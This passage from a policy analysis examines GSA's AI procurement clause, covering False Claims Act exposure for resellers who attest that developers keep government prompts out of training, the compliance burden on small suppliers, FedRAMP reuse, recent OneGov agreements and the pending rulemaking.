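The cap doesn't limit liability under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. A company is liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment, or knowingly makes a false statement that is material to such a claim. It can owe three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each claim. A whistleblower, such as an engineer at the developer, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

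A reseller is at risk because it may have to vouch for what happens on the developer's servers, where it can't see whether the developer deleted an agency's prompts or used them for training.

The Act doesn't cover honest mistakes, but "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as well as actual knowledge. How the reseller checked its claims therefore matters a great deal. A reseller that obtained a specific written attestation, asked how the developer kept government prompts out of training and saw nothing suspicious in the answers may have breached its contract, but it has a good defense against a fraud claim. A reseller that never asked the developer but assured the agency there was no training would be at much greater risk, especially if the developer's public terms allowed training on customers' prompts.

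If the developer knew that its attestation was false, it may itself be liable, even without a government contract, because the False Claims Act also applies to anyone who knowingly causes another company to submit a false claim.

The damages could be much larger than the decommissioning cap. If a court decided that the violation made the chatbot worthless to the agency, the loss on a fully paid $2 million order would be $2 million, and triple damages would be $6 million. A court could also find that most of the service had value, which would reduce the damages considerably.

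Prompt reporting may help a supplier's defense. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government pays a claim in full while knowing that a requirement was violated, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that receives the 72-hour notice and keeps paying would find it harder to argue later that the violation mattered to its payments. The notice wouldn't protect the supplier against claims over earlier invoices that it submitted knowing of the violation.

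Suppliers should also be careful about wording. A reseller can truthfully state that the developer has attested in writing that it doesn't train on government data. If the reseller states as fact that no training takes place, it is vouching for something it can't check. Contracting officers may prefer the stronger statement, but resellers could reply, citing Koses's memo, that the GSAR can't require a certification from a contractor unless a particular statute allows it. It is debatable whether an "attestation" counts as a certification under that rule, though the False Claims Act covers false statements either way.

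### The burden on suppliers

The Alliance for Digital Innovation had warned that some of the final terms could keep technology companies out of the government market, and in October it was still working through their implications. Will's article doesn't identify the terms, so the complaint is hard to assess, although a reseller's liability for a developer it can't control would be a reasonable concern.

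In August, PSC had asked GSA for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens. GSA allowed 21 days between issuing the text and requiring it in new solicitations. Neither Will nor Wiley describes a later start for small companies or for the more difficult duties. Existing Schedule contractors get some extra time because they first have to accept a modification, but companies answering new solicitations get none.

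Small companies have a good argument for relief, since much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on how much they sell. Suppose a supplier spends $40,000 on legal review, new subcontract terms and a system for deletion records. That is 2% of a $2 million order but 40% of a $100,000 one. The Association for Competitive Technology told GSA that the June draft would burden small firms disproportionately and asked for technical assistance.

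The September text helps small firms that use LLMs only internally, because it normally doesn't cover them. It does less for small firms that sell AI products. Exempting those sellers completely would be a mistake, since a leak from a ten-person company can do as much harm as one from Microsoft. GSA could help them more safely by publishing model subcontract terms and a standard attestation form, so that each small supplier wouldn't have to pay a lawyer to write its own.

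GSA could also accept the FedRAMP authorizations that many cloud suppliers already hold. BSA suggested something similar for foreign open-weight models, but the idea is more persuasive for ordinary cloud security. FedRAMP already requires an assessment of a service's security controls, so there is little point in making the supplier prove its encryption again.

A FedRAMP authorization isn't evidence that a developer keeps prompts out of its training data, protects usage records that could be revealing, or gives notice when a model gets worse. A sensible compromise would be to accept the authorization as proof of the security duties it covers and ask for separate evidence on the rest.

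GSA's spokesperson told Will that the agency was using feedback to "reduce duplicative compliance burdens". That description fits the narrower flowdown rule, which exempts companies that never handle government data. It is less convincing for FedRAMP, because neither Will nor Wiley describes a term that lets suppliers reuse an authorization as proof of compliance.

### What suppliers have done since

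Major AI companies have continued to sign agreements with GSA. OpenAI agreed to new OneGov terms in September, before GSA issued the final clause (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). Anthropic's expanded agreement came on 27 October, eight days after the clause became mandatory in new solicitations.

A small Maryland company, (US)AI, has also signed. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reported on 23 October that the company would offer agencies discounts until 30 September 2028. The company is not USAi, which is GSA's own AI service.

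These agreements are weak evidence that suppliers accept the clause. Wilkinson's report on Anthropic doesn't mention the clause, and it is unconfirmed whether any of the three agreements contains it. So far, no supplier is publicly known to have left GSA's contracts because of the clause or to have won an exception. But companies rarely announce decisions not to bid, and negotiated exceptions often stay in unpublished contract files. The response to Refresh 34 should be more informative, because every existing Schedule supplier will have to accept or refuse the modification.

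### The coming rulemaking

GSA still has to put the clause through notice and comment. A federal statute, 41 U.S.C. 1707, generally requires agencies to publish a procurement policy for comment before it takes effect if the policy would impose significant costs on contractors. A company could challenge the clause by arguing that GSA should have completed this process first. GSA could answer that it took comments on the June draft and named a deviation as a possible next step. The company's best reply might be that the September text contains definitions that were not in the draft.

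The wording may change again during the rulemaking. The FAR Council, which maintains the government-wide rules, has started turning its own deviations into regulations. According to Covington, its proposed rule on negotiated contracts makes some notable changes to the earlier deviation. Suppliers should therefore make it easy to modify the parts of their systems that depend on GSA's exact wording.

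The FAR still has no equivalent clause, although Palantir suggested adding one. Bradley thought the FAR Council was likely to make a rule, since OMB has told agencies across the government to adopt similar requirements. Until the council acts, a developer may have to sell the same model to one agency under GSA's clause, to another under the Defense Department's "any lawful use" terms, and to a third under that agency's own interpretation of OMB's memo.
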